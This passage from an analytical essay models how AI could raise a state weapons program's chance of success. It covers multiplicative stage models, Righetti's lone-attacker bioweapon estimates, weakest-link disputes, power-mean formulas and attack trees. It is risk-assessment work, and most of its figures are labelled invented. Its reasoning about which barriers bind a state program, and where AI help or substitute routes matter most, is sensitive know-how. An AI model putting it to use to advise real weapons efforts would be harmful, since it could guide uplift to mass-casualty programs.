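The same limit applies to the whole program, whose total ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by its starting chance of success. Large multipliers are therefore possible only for programs that start with a low chance of success. The example program could improve its chance by a factor of up to 8.3, but a program that started with an even chance could at most double it.

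To save work, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* skips expert estimates of AI's effect on any step with a baseline chance of success of at least 85%, because such steps have little headroom. This is sensible for one step, since improving it could raise the overall chance of success by no more than 18%. But improving three such steps could raise it by up to 63%, slightly more than the broad gains do. A state program with competent staff may have many such steps, so the shortcut is less suitable for it than for an attacker who struggles at most steps.

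Anterola and colleagues use headroom to offer some reassurance about biological attacks. They write that AI helps most with stages that depend on information, and that even a very large gain there may not raise the overall chance of success much while the physical stages remain very unlikely to succeed. When the chances of each stage are multiplied, doubling the chance at an easy stage doubles the total, however hard the other stages are. The total can still stay low, either because the easy stage was already near certain and its chance could not double, or because the total doubled but was still tiny.

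The second reason is weaker for a state. If the physical stages have a combined chance of 1 in 1,000, doubling the chance at an earlier stage from 0.4 to 0.8 adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the overall chance of success. If specialist staff and proper facilities have raised that combined chance to 1 in 4, the same improvement adds ten points. Anterola and colleagues also warn that the reassurance may not last, because laboratory automation and AI design tools are starting to affect the physical stages too. They add that when a stage has several alternative routes, counting only one of them understates the overall chance.

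### Righetti's model of lone attackers

Righetti's model of lone attackers, meaning one to five people acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, is the fullest published example of a multiplicative model in this field. Its parameters include the number of people in a group, the share with the laboratory skill, the share who would try in a given year, the share of skilled people who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

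Righetti divides the world's potential attackers into three groups by education. The table gives each group's values, with arrows showing what changes when AI becomes a capable coach for laboratory work and planning.

| Group | People | Laboratory success | Practical success | Attempts per million capable people a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorates in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 |
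| Science graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The ten-point rise in laboratory success for science graduates is part of the scenario's definition. The doubling for people with doctorates reflects Righetti's judgement that a tool able to teach novices would help experts somewhat too. Righetti also doubles the attempt rate in the two less expert groups, reasoning that more people might try if they expected to succeed.

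The chance of practical success stays level even though AI helps with planning. At the baseline, anyone who manages the laboratory work is probably unusually able, and so has a better than average chance of overcoming the practical obstacles. That advantage shrinks once AI helps less able people complete the first step, but Righetti assumes that the help with planning roughly makes up for it. In terms of the chain rule, a gain at one stage changes who reaches the next, and therefore changes the conditional chance of success there.

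The chance of escalation stays at 20%. Righetti's simulations draw each parameter from a range, so the 90% intervals are wide. The annual probability of an epidemic rises sevenfold, from 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) at the baseline to 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) with AI. Much of the uncertainty is common to both estimates, so the overlap between their intervals is little guide to whether AI raises the risk. If the true chance of escalation were 10%, for instance, both probabilities would halve and the sevenfold rise would remain.

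The number of capable people rises 11-fold, more than the probability does. Multiplying the table's rounded figures by hand gives a ninefold rise because it ignores the ranges, but it makes it easy to see why the number of people rises more than the probability.

| Group | Capable people | Expected attempts per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorates in laboratory biology | 20,000 → 40,000 | 6.0 → 12 |
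| Science graduates | 52,000 → 572,000 | 1.6 → 34 |
| Everyone else | 52,000 → 520,000 | 0.5 → 10 |
| Total | 124,000 → 1,132,000 | 8.1 → 57 |

At the baseline, people with doctorates are only 16% of those who are capable, but they account for about three-quarters of expected attempts because Righetti assumes their attempt rate is ten times that of science graduates. AI only doubles the number of capable people with doctorates, and nearly all the newly capable people belong to groups that seldom try. The average attempt rate among capable people therefore falls by almost a quarter, even though it doubles within two of the three groups. The number of capable people rises ninefold, but expected attempts rise only sevenfold.

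Without the assumed doubling of attempt rates, expected attempts would rise only about fourfold. Much of the headline increase therefore depends on a judgement about motivation, a parameter that Righetti considers among the least supported by evidence.

The model multiplies within each group and adds across groups. Its overall ratio is therefore an average of the groups' ratios, weighted by each group's share of the baseline risk. The saving in a program's time is likewise an average, weighted by the length of its stages. The group with most of the risk gained least, which lowered the average.

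Compounding is clearer when Righetti varies two parameters for science graduates alone, starting from about 2,000 expected deaths a year. Raising their laboratory success to 10% gives fewer than 10,000 deaths, and raising their attempt rate to one per million gives fewer than 33,000. Doing both gives more than 100,000, over twice the sum of the two separate increases. Compounding has a much larger effect here than with gains of 2% because the parameters rise 10-fold and more than 30-fold.

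Eleven reviewers made their own estimates. Six were subject experts and five were "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting competitions. Their median estimate was a rise from 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%). The experts alone estimated a smaller, threefold rise, from 0.2% to 0.6%. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's own figures and reasoning, so their rough agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be. Their uncertainty also grew as the chain got longer. The typical range spanned about a factor of ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the probability of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths.

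Righetti's model leaves out state programs, and most of the sevenfold rise would not carry over to one. A state program is a single actor that has already decided to build a weapon, so the number of people and the attempt rate both become 1. Escalation and deaths concern what happens after someone uses a weapon, not whether a program can finish one.

That leaves laboratory and practical success. Laboratory success corresponds to the technical chances at stages A to E and would likewise enter a state model as a conditional probability that multiplies the others. Practical success would have to be split, with the difficulty of setting up a working facility counted in the technical stages and the risk of discovery counted in the detection rate.

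Even where the terms still apply to a state program, their values would need new estimates. Righetti's figures for laboratory success depend on how long people keep trying, and most lone attackers give up early. Righetti expects about 8% of those who put in a month of work to last a year. A tool that speeds up learning raises their chance of success because more of them succeed before they quit. A state pays its staff to continue, so the same tool might shorten its schedule and leave its chance of success almost unchanged.

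The group with doctorates is the closest to a state's specialists, and AI doubles its chance of success in the laboratory from 20% to 40%. If a state team already had an 80% chance at comparable work, no tool could raise that chance by more than a quarter, to 100%. Righetti gives a similar reason for studying lone attackers: AI can make less difference to an actor who is already likely to succeed.

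## The weakest link

When the chances of success at each stage multiply, an improvement at any stage raises the overall chance. Many assessments of AI and weapons instead rest on the weakest-link argument that help outside the hardest stage changes little. The term "weakest link" covers three separate claims, which lead to different conclusions about the same program.

### Three claims under one name

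In the strict version of the weakest-link model, the result is only as good as the worst stage, so gains elsewhere do nothing. In the loose version, the worst stage limits the result most, but the other stages still affect it. In the all-or-nothing version, no gain matters unless AI completes the hard stage by itself.

The next table applies two rules to the example program. The strict minimum rule takes the lowest of the five chances as the result, and the product rule multiplies all five.

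| Change | Strict minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.30 | 0.121 |
| Gains outside C | 0.30 | 0.177 |
| C rises to 0.5, nothing else changes | 0.50 | 0.202 |
| C becomes certain, nothing else changes | 0.70 | 0.403 |

The gains outside stage C raise the chance of success by 46% under the product but have no effect under the strict minimum. The product is the right calculation when every stage must work, so the strict claim is false for the program's chance of success. The 0.3 at stage C is only a ceiling, since a program cannot complete all five stages more often than it completes C. Anterola and colleagues correctly write that the chance of completing a whole attack is "bounded by its most binding stage", which fits their own model, a product. But the program's chance of success, 0.121, is well below 0.3, and gains at the other stages can close some of that gap.

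The strict minimum does describe rates of output. Suppose, with invented figures, that stages A to E could process 10, 8, 3, 7 and 8 batches a month. The program would finish three batches a month, and doubling the capacity of every stage except C would not change that. Economists call this a Leontief structure, in which inputs combine in fixed proportions and a surplus of any one input adds nothing to output.

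*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) uses a Leontief structure to model AI taking over steps in a sequence of work. In the model, the benefit depends on the number and position of those steps, because AI can do several adjacent steps as one chain. A firm may even give AI a step that people do better, if it falls between steps that AI already does. A tool that could do six scattered tasks within a stage might therefore help less than one that could do four in a row.

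The all-or-nothing claim fails under both rules. If AI raises the chance of success at stage C from 0.3 to 0.5, the overall result improves by two-thirds under either rule, even though AI is far from completing the stage by itself. The claim holds only for an actor whose chance at the hard stage is zero and stays at zero with partial help.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI reasoned in roughly this way about its o1 models. OpenAI judged that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but could not enable non-experts to create one, because that takes hands-on laboratory skills the models cannot replace. This argument is reasonable for people who lack those skills and cannot acquire them, but it does not apply to a state program that employs people who have them.

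### One formula for three models

A single formula contains the additive, multiplicative and weakest-link models:

Y = (sum of wᵢ × xᵢʳ)^(1/r)

Here xᵢ is the level of stage i, wᵢ is its weight, and the weights sum to 1. r determines how far a strong stage can make up for a weak one. Mathematicians call the formula a power mean, and economists use it as a production function with a "constant elasticity of substitution".

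At r = 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted average. As r approaches 0, it becomes a geometric mean, in which the levels multiply. When r is negative, small levels produce large terms in the sum. At r = −5, a level of 0.9 becomes 1.7 and a level of 0.3 becomes 412, so the weakest stage makes up nearly all of the sum. As r falls towards minus infinity, Y approaches the lowest level.

Suppose five equally weighted stages start at a level of 1, and AI doubles four of them but leaves the fifth unchanged. At r = 1, Y is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1, or 1.80. At r = −1, it is 1 ÷ (0.8 ÷ 2 + 0.2 ÷ 1), or 1.67. The table gives the results for other values of r and for two other changes.

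| r | Model | Four stages doubled | Four stages improved without limit | One stage halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Additive | 1.80 | No ceiling | 0.90 |
| Near 0 | Multiplicative | 1.74 | No ceiling | 0.87 |
| −1 | Between the two | 1.67 | 5.00 | 0.83 |
| −5 | Close to weakest link | 1.35 | 1.38 | 0.67 |
| Towards minus infinity | Weakest link | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Doubling four of the stages gives a result between 1.67 and 1.80 for any r between −1 and 1, so the exact value of r in that range matters little. It matters much more for larger improvements. At r = −1, unlimited progress at four stages would multiply the result by five. At r = −5, unlimited progress would add almost nothing to the gain from doubling them.

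Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use the term "weak links" for every case where r is below 0. Each task is then essential, and even infinite output at some tasks leaves the total finite. This is the loose version of the weakest-link claim, because improvements at other tasks still raise output in their model. They cite an estimate of how easily capital and labour substitute for each other, which corresponds to an r between −1.5 and −1. At those values, doubling four of five stages still raises the result by more than 60%.

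That estimate describes an economy, which can usually offset part of a shortage of one input by using more of another. A weapons program may have less room to substitute. The value of r may also differ between pairs of stages and change over time. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a single constant parameter of this kind for how human and AI labour combine. It describes this treatment as "quite simplified" and the real patterns as likely to be much richer.

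The formula can mislead an analyst in two ways. First, the multiplicative result of 1.74 is an average per stage. If all five stages must work and AI doubles the chance of success at four of them, the program's overall chance of success rises 16-fold (1.74 to the fifth power). Second, the value of r depends on what the analyst measures. Stage times add, so r is 1 for a program's time but −1 for its speed, which gives the harmonic mean behind Amdahl's law.

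In this formula, the claim that a 1% improvement matters most at the worst stage means that r is below 0. If the levels are the five chances in the example program, with equal weights, and every stage improves by 1%, then stage C, the worst stage, contributes 9% of the resulting gain at r = 1, 20% near r = 0 (the same as every other stage), 40% at r = −1 and 97% at r = −5.

When r is below 0, speeding up more stages can help more than speeding up the same stages further. Jones and Tonetti estimate that US businesses would have lost about 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. The estimate depends on when each task was automated, which they established by querying ChatGPT's research tool, a measurement they call "heroic". If something similar holds for a weapons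 program, a tool that helps at a new stage may matter more than a better tool for a stage that AI already speeds up.

As r falls, doubling four stages achieves less, but halving one stage does more damage. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that for society as a whole, weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damage to one link can do great harm. Likewise, a state program that depends heavily on its worst stage gains little from AI at the other stages, but a failure at any one stage can hurt it badly.

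### Dikes and O-rings

The strict minimum and the product have different origins in economics. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer illustrated weakest-link goods with a low island ringed by dikes. The lowest dike determines how well everyone is protected, so raising any other dike is wasted effort.

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer 1993) models production in which a mistake at any of several tasks can spoil the result. The qualities of the tasks multiply, as *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb 2026) makes explicit, so a better worker at any task raises the value of the product, even if another task is done less well. The theory is therefore not a strict weakest-link model, although Jones and Tonetti cite Kremer as a source for their weak links. Its name can suggest otherwise because it refers to the failed seals that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

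Kremer's model does share one feature with the weakest-link argument. It assumes that several low-skill workers cannot replace one high-skill worker, according to the encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory*. A program with this property could not fix a poor stage just by hiring more people.

In the multiplicative model, gains at one stage also make gains at the others more valuable. In the example program, an extra five percentage points at stage C, the hardest stage, add 2.0 points to the overall chance of success at the baseline, but 3.0 points after the gains at the other stages. Under the strict minimum, they add five points in both cases.

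The strict version may appeal partly because people tend to fix the weakest part first. Tuck School of Business' *Why Managers May Forgo Small Wins* describes research on this "worst-first heuristic". Participants needed two uncertain events to both happen, and could raise the chance of the weaker one by 15 percentage points or the stronger one by 30. The better choice depends on the sizes of the gains as well as on which event is weaker. Suppose the chances were 0.4 and 0.6. Improving the weaker event would give a joint chance of 0.55 × 0.6, or 0.33, while improving the stronger would give 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36, so fixing the worst first would be a mistake. If the chances were 0.3 and 0.7, it would be correct, because improving the weaker event would give 0.315 and improving the stronger would give 0.30.

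### The dispute over biological risk

A dispute about biological weapons involves all three claims. It began over whether the many actors with few resources pose a greater threat than the few with a lot. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models an attack as a chain of N independent steps. An actor's chance of success at each step rises with its power along an S-shaped curve. Power is distributed among actors according to a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

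One analysis finds that if an attack happened, a powerful actor would probably be responsible, because weak actors rarely complete a long series of steps. With fewer steps, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. Suppose, with invented figures, that weak actors have a 0.5 chance of completing each step and strong actors 0.9, and that there are 1,000 weak actors for every strong one. With 12 steps, a strong actor is 1,157 times as likely as a weak one to finish, so a completed attack is slightly more likely to come from a strong actor. With eight steps, a strong actor is only 110 times as likely to finish, so a completed attack is about nine times as likely to come from a weak actor.

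Shortening the chain from 12 steps to eight also raises the strong actor's chance of finishing, from 28% to 43%. Risk can therefore shift towards weaker actors even when a state makes a large gain.

Sandberg and Nelson also find that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits an actor most. This is because of the S-shaped curve. A step well within an actor's power is near the top of the curve, where success is almost certain and there is little room to improve. Most failures occur at steps close to or beyond the actor's power. This supports the loose claim. It also means that the binding stage depends on the actor, because the same step can be near the top of the curve for a state and near the bottom for a novice.

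Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, use this work to argue that cumulative gains matter. ESM3 is an AI model for designing proteins, and they want its provider to face the EU's obligations for models with systemic risk. They judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps in a standard chain easier, but acknowledge that these judgements are subjective.

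They present Peppin and colleagues as opponents who make the all-or-nothing claim that a biological tool adds to real-world risk only if it changes the chain "unilaterally". Peppin and colleagues make the more modest argument that the likelihood of an attack may stay low even if AI improves access to information. They reason that information is only an early part of the chain and that later steps need materials, equipment and practised skill, and they know of no empirical study connecting better information to success at those later steps. They ask for analysis of the whole chain.

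Qureshi and colleagues reply that easing several steps raises the chance of success because it effectively shortens the chain. Easing any step does raise the overall chance when the steps' chances are multiplied, but comparing this to shortening the chain overstates the effect. Sandberg and Nelson's result about shorter chains concerns the number of necessary steps, and a step drops out only when success at it becomes certain. If each of seven steps has a 0.5 chance, raising four of them to 0.6 about doubles the overall chance, from 0.8% to 1.6%, whereas removing those four steps multiplies it by 16, to 12.5%.

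Both sides can therefore be right about a weak actor, whose chance of success may double and still be low. Peppin and colleagues are less reassuring about states. They think the risks from biological tools are largely confined to state actors and other sophisticated users, though they note that even experts with state backing have struggled to get the results they wanted. They were also writing in December 2024, and much more capable models have since replaced the ones they discussed.

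Montague, in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), takes the weakest-link argument furthest. Montague holds that for one class of high-consequence weapon, a single late testing stage is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the stages before it. The argument has four premises:

- The outcome of the tests depends mostly on conditions outside the laboratory, so a developer cannot calculate it from the design.
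- A result for one design does not carry over to the next, so each change requires new tests.
- Each round has to wait for the results of the one before.
- An actor who avoids the stage has to put the same effort into another.

Montague concludes from these that only a well-resourced actor acting on purpose could succeed, and that AI would not change this, because real-world data is scarce and no amount of computing power can supply it.

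Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who in Montague's reading place most of the danger with numerous weak actors. But Sandberg and Nelson's main result is closer to Montague's view, since they also find that a powerful actor is more likely to be the source when the chain has many steps. According to Montague, they also acknowledged that one step much harder than the rest might overturn their conclusion.

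If the premises hold, the hard stage would also dominate under an additive model, because a stage that accounts for 99.99% of the effort leaves almost nothing to save elsewhere. But the factor of tens of thousands or more is Montague's judgement, not a measurement, and the conclusion about AI does not quite follow. The total effort at such a stage is the effort per round of testing multiplied by the number of rounds. Even if AI could not reduce the effort per round, better designs might reduce the number of rounds.

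Montague's hard stage excludes individuals and small groups because they cannot afford it, but a state can. Montague worries less about states because they have easier ways to make war, but that affects whether a state would start such a program. For a state that has already decided to start one, the stage is expensive and slow, and AI might shorten it slightly.

### Tacit knowledge and organisation

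The main barrier in a state program may not belong to any one stage. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues that assessments of new technology give too much weight to written information. Written instructions leave out tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people cannot put fully into words. No single person can hold all of this knowledge, because some of it exists only in a team that works together or in how an organisation arranges its work.

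The main evidence comes from the Soviet biological weapons program. A Russian institute designed a weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a production site in Kazakhstan, but the staff there could not make it work. The site took five years to produce the weapon. The staff gained the knowledge they lacked only when a team from the institute came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to local equipment, conditions and expertise took another three years of experiments, and the final product differed from the original.

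Ouagrham-Gormley expects the same difficulty with AI. A novice cannot tell whether AI-generated instructions are correct, and even correct instructions do not give the novice the skill to carry them out or adapt them. Experts can interpret the advice better, but they still have to test it in the laboratory. Integration, the work of fitting the stages together over time, is another difficulty.

Some researchers dispute the premise about tacit knowledge. Anterola and colleagues cite 2025 reports of current models guiding users through demanding laboratory procedures, and of systems that combine AI with robots and smart glasses to assist people as they work. They add that none of this demonstrates a complete path to a weapon. Ouagrham-Gormley would presumably answer that a successful procedure in one laboratory is still far from a working program.

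The Soviet case is strong evidence that tacit knowledge slows a state down, but weaker evidence that it stops one. The transfer eventually succeeded because the state could send its experts and pay for years of trials. For a state, much of this barrier may therefore be delay. Suppose each of the four handovers between stages in the example program took six months, bringing the total to 84 months. If AI cut every stage by 20% but left the handovers unchanged, the program would take 72 months, a saving of 14% instead of 20%.

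If each handover also had a 0.9 chance of success, the program's overall chance would fall from 0.121 to 0.079. The broad gains would still multiply that chance by 1.61, to 0.128, but they would add fewer percentage points. An analyst who lists only the technical stages will therefore overestimate both the percentage of time AI saves and the percentage-point rise in the chance of success, even if every figure for those stages is right.

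### What binds a state

The barriers in these arguments fall into four types: knowledge, skill, materials and organisation. Chan and colleagues write that AI gives lone actors mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while expertise and physical execution still constrain them. Organised groups can pool skills and infrastructure, and so turn better information into practical capacity. A state program can do this to a greater extent because it can buy equipment, train staff and keep trying.

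A state program also has problems that an individual does not. Ouagrham-Gormley writes that most covert programs start with little or no relevant expertise, and that secrecy leads them to organise and manage their work in ways that hinder learning. This qualifies the assumption that a state program begins with expert staff, since it may have experts at some stages and near-novices at others. Obtaining materials can also become an organisational problem. Ouagrham-Gormley notes that export controls force programs to get equipment from several sources, and that the parts may not work together, which leads to further research and delay.

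The next table gives invented chances of overcoming each type of barrier, assuming that an actor must overcome all four.

| Barrier | Lone novice | State program |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Skill | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Materials | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Organisation | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| All four (product) | 0.00018 | 0.27 |

If AI supplied all the missing knowledge, the novice's overall chance would rise fivefold but stay below one in a thousand, while the state's would rise by only 5%. If AI instead raised the state's chance of organising its work successfully from 0.4 to 0.5, the state's overall chance would rise by 25%. For a state like this, an AI tool for planning, record-keeping or training could matter more than one that answered hard scientific questions.

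A test of whether AI gives novices better information would not detect this, because it would measure the barrier where a state has the least room to improve, using people whose main difficulty the state has largely solved. Any given state could have a different pattern in reality. A wealthy state with a long record in the relevant science might have no barrier as low as 0.4, while a poorer one might struggle most with materials.

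### How the limit moves

Expanding the slowest stage raises output only until another stage becomes the limit. In the invented production line, stages A to E can process 10, 8, 3, 7 and 8 batches a month. Tripling the capacity of stage C from three to nine raises output from three to seven, the most that stage D can process. Increasing D to nine as well adds one more batch, since B and E can each handle only eight. The program can go beyond eight only by improving both B and E.

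Gains that had no effect can start to matter when the weakest stage improves. If AI had already doubled the capacity of every stage except C, output would still be three batches a month, and an assessor would correctly find no benefit. But if stage C's capacity then tripled, output would rise to nine batches a month, rather than the seven it would have reached without the earlier gains.

The chance of success follows the same pattern, but without the initial period of no effect. If success at stage C of the example program became certain, the overall chance would rise to 0.40 for the baseline program and to 0.59 for one that already had the gains outside C. A state that has used AI widely at its easier stages is therefore better placed to benefit from a breakthrough at the hard one, whatever its source.

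In less strict models, improving the weakest stage spreads the limit across several stages instead of moving it entirely to the next weakest. At r = −5, stage C contributes 97% of the benefit from a small equal improvement to every stage. If its chance of success rose from 0.3 to 0.7, matching stage D, each of the two would contribute 30%. An analyst who had identified a single binding stage would then need to watch at least two.

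The stage that limits a program can also be hard to recognise in advance. Montague explains that people did not see the late testing stage as the main difficulty because earlier stages were once so hard that few looked beyond them. They noticed it as biotechnology made those earlier stages easier. A weapons program could likewise face another barrier behind the one that now looks decisive, and so move more slowly than expected even after AI had solved its best-known problem.

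Today's barriers may also fall as automation reaches the physical stages, so Anterola and colleagues describe the reassurance that weakest links provide as "a monitored, time-limited assumption rather than a standing fact". An estimate of which stage limits a program therefore needs a date and a description of the actor.

A program can also shift its own limit by reassigning people. Gans and Goldfarb model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better, so automating one task changes the value of automating the others. Suppose a team within stage C spends 40 of every 100 hours on its hardest task, and AI halves the time needed for everything else. The team could then spend 70 hours on the hardest task, 75% more than before, even though AI didn't help with that task. The benefit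 depends on whether more expert time improves the result. It would for a difficult calculation or a delicate procedure, but not for a test that takes a fixed number of months.

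## Fault trees and attack trees

A formula with a single value of r assumes that all stages of a program combine in the same way. Engineers who study accidents use a more flexible method, probabilistic risk assessment. They draw a system as a tree, specify how the parts combine at each junction, and calculate the chance of the event at the top. The same tree can contain both steps that must all succeed and steps that can replace one another.

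### AND gates and OR gates

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works down to the smaller events that could cause it. Events are joined by gates: the event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, while any one of them is enough at an OR gate. For example, a plant with two backup pumps loses its backup cooling only if both pumps fail, so an AND gate joins the two pump failures. Either a broken wire or a seized motor can stop a pump, so an OR gate joins those two causes.

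According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the nuclear industry took up probabilistic risk assessment after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The US nuclear regulator published the leading guide to fault trees, the *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, in 1981. NASA had given up on probabilistic risk calculations after an early one produced an unacceptably low chance of mission success, and returned to them only after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

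An attack tree applies the same drawing to an adversary's goal, with the goal at the top and the adversary's basic steps at the bottom. The security writer Bruce Schneier introduced the term in 1999, and *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) formally defined the idea. In one of the paper's examples, a burglar entering a building has to open the door, which also requires stealing the key, forcing the lock or picking it. An AND gate joins opening the door to an OR gate with those three options as inputs, so there are three complete ways in.

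The attack tree for the example program has one AND gate and five inputs, stages A to E. Its fault tree has an OR gate instead, because the program fails if any stage fails.

### Cut sets and importance

A minimal cut set is a set of events that is enough to cause the event at the top of a fault tree, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed. The example program has five minimal cut sets for failure, each containing the failure of one stage. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) defines a minimal attack in the same way for attack trees, as a set of steps that reaches the goal only if every step is included. The example program has one minimal attack, which contains all five stages.

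Now suppose AI opens a second route through stage C. The program then has two minimal attacks, one for each route. Failure of the original route is no longer a cut set by itself, because the second route must also fail. An analyst who only adjusted the five chances of success would miss this change.

Cut sets do not measure how much each stage matters. For that, engineers use importance measures, of which one of the oldest is named after the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum:

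importance of a stage = chance of overall success if the stage is certain to work − chance of overall success if it is certain to fail

If stage C is certain to work, the example program's chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.40. If stage C is certain to fail, the chance is zero. The importance of C is the difference, 0.40. The importance of D is 0.17, that of B and E is 0.15 each, and that of A is 0.13.

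Multiplying a stage's importance by its gain in percentage points gives the gain for the whole program, so one extra point at stage C adds 0.40 of a point overall. Birnbaum's measure shows where an extra point would add the most to the whole program, but not whether AI could provide it.

### A rule for each quantity

In Mauw and Oostdijk's method, calculating any quantity for an attack tree requires a value for each basic step, a rule for AND gates and a rule for OR gates. The cost of the cheapest attack is the sum of the branch costs at an AND gate and the lowest branch cost at an OR gate, where the adversary chooses one branch. The skill an attack requires is the highest level needed by any branch at an AND gate and the lowest at an OR gate.

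Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give similar rules for time and probability. They use a separate "sequential AND" gate for steps that must happen in order, because times add only when steps run in sequence.

The next table combines these rules with the production-line example's rule for output. It adds a column for a program that tries every route at once instead of choosing one.

| Quantity | AND gate | OR gate, one route chosen | OR gate, all routes tried at once |
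|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Sum | Lowest | Sum |
| Time, steps in sequence | Sum | Shortest | Time of the first route to succeed |
| Time, steps in parallel | Longest | Shortest | Time of the first route to succeed |
| Skill required | Highest | Lowest | Highest |
| Output per month | Lowest | Highest | Sum |
| Chance of success | Product | Highest | 1 − product of the chances of failure |
| Chance of escaping detection | Product | Highest | Product |

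The products assume that the chances are independent or, at an AND gate, that each is conditional on the steps before it.

Whether gains add, multiply or are limited by the weakest link therefore depends on the quantity being measured. In the example program, the same five stages at the same AND gate follow all three models. Savings in cost and time add, gains in the chance of success multiply, and output and required skill follow the strict weakest-link model.

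Suppose stages A to E require skill levels of 3, 4, 8, 6 and 5 out of 10 (these figures are invented). The program then needs a team at level 8. If AI lowers the requirement at stage D from 6 to 4, the program still needs level 8, although it may well save time and money at D. If AI lowers the requirement at C from 8 to 5, the program needs level 6, because D is now the most demanding stage. An assessor who considers only whether AI helps with the hardest stage could therefore judge the required skill correctly but miss savings at other stages.

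The rules for OR gates can mislead an analyst who applies them one at a time. Suppose the main route through stage C takes 24 months, costs 100 units and has a 0.3 chance of success, as before, while a second route takes 30 months, costs 60 units and has a 0.2 chance. The shortest time is 24 months, the lowest cost is 60 units and the best chance is 0.3, but no single route offers all three. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues avoid this error by calculating a Pareto front, a list of the options that no other option beats or equals on every quantity. Both routes would be on it, because the first is faster and more likely to succeed, while the second is cheaper.

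### Substitute routes

If the program tries both routes through stage C and they succeed or fail independently, the stage fails only when both routes fail:

chance at C = 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44

The program's overall chance of success rises from 0.121 to 0.177, even though the other four stages have not improved and the main route is no easier. The gains outside C produce almost the same increase. A bottleneck gives less protection when there are substitutes for it.

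With two more routes like the second, the chance at stage C would be 0.64, close to the 0.7 at stage D, so four poor routes can turn the worst stage into an ordinary one. This calculation assumes that the routes fail for different reasons. If they rely on the same scarce material or the same few experts, they will tend to fail together and the true chance will be lower.

Montague argues that one late testing stage dominates a program, partly on the premise that avoiding the stage takes as much effort as completing it. In a tree, this premise means that the OR gate at that stage has no easy branch. A critic could look for such a branch without disputing how hard the testing is.

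Gains on substitute routes partly overlap. Ten extra percentage points on the main route would raise the chance of success at stage C by eight points, and ten on the second route would raise it by seven. Both together would raise it by 14 points, not 15, because the program would sometimes succeed by both routes when it needed only one. At an AND gate, however, a gain at one stage increases the effect of gains at the others.

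A program that can afford only one route chooses the main one, so the second adds nothing to the program's chance of success unless that route's own chance rises above 0.3. A program that can afford both could run them side by side, which would cost 160 units instead of 100. It could instead start the second route only if the main one failed, which would happen 70% of the time. Stage C would then average 142 units, but it would take an average of 45 months instead of 24. A state with plenty of money can run both routes at once and get the higher chance without the delay, which is one reason a bottleneck may hold back a rich program less than a poor one.

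### Counting a step twice

An analyst can draw the same program in more than one way. One tree shows stage A followed by a choice of routes at stage C, and another lists two complete plans, each starting with A. Mauw and Oostdijk prove that both trees give the same answer if the AND rule distributes over the OR rule, as multiplication distributes over addition. The rules for finding the lowest cost meet this condition. Stage A costs 10 units and the routes at C cost 100 and 60, so the first tree gives 10 + 60, or 70. The second gives the lower of 110 and 70, which is also 70.

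The cost of stopping an adversary fails the test. A defender must stop every plan, but can stop each one by blocking a single step. Suppose that blocking stage A costs 5, blocking the main route at C costs 3 and blocking the second route costs 4. In the first drawing, the defender can block A for 5 or both routes for 7, so the minimum cost is 5. In the list of plans, the cheapest way to stop each plan is to block its route at C, for a total of 7. This total is too high because it treats the plans separately, although blocking A once stops both. Mauw and Oostdijk conclude that an analyst cannot always calculate such a quantity by moving up the tree one gate at a time.

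The same problem affects the chance of success when a program tries several routes. The complete plan using the main route has a 0.121 chance of success, and the one using the second route has a 0.081 chance. Treating these as independent attempts gives an overall chance of 0.192 instead of 0.177, because the two plans share stages A, B, D and E, and the program doesn't get a second try at those stages. An analyst who imagines several complete ways to build a weapon and then combines their chances will tend to overestimate the risk for the same reason.

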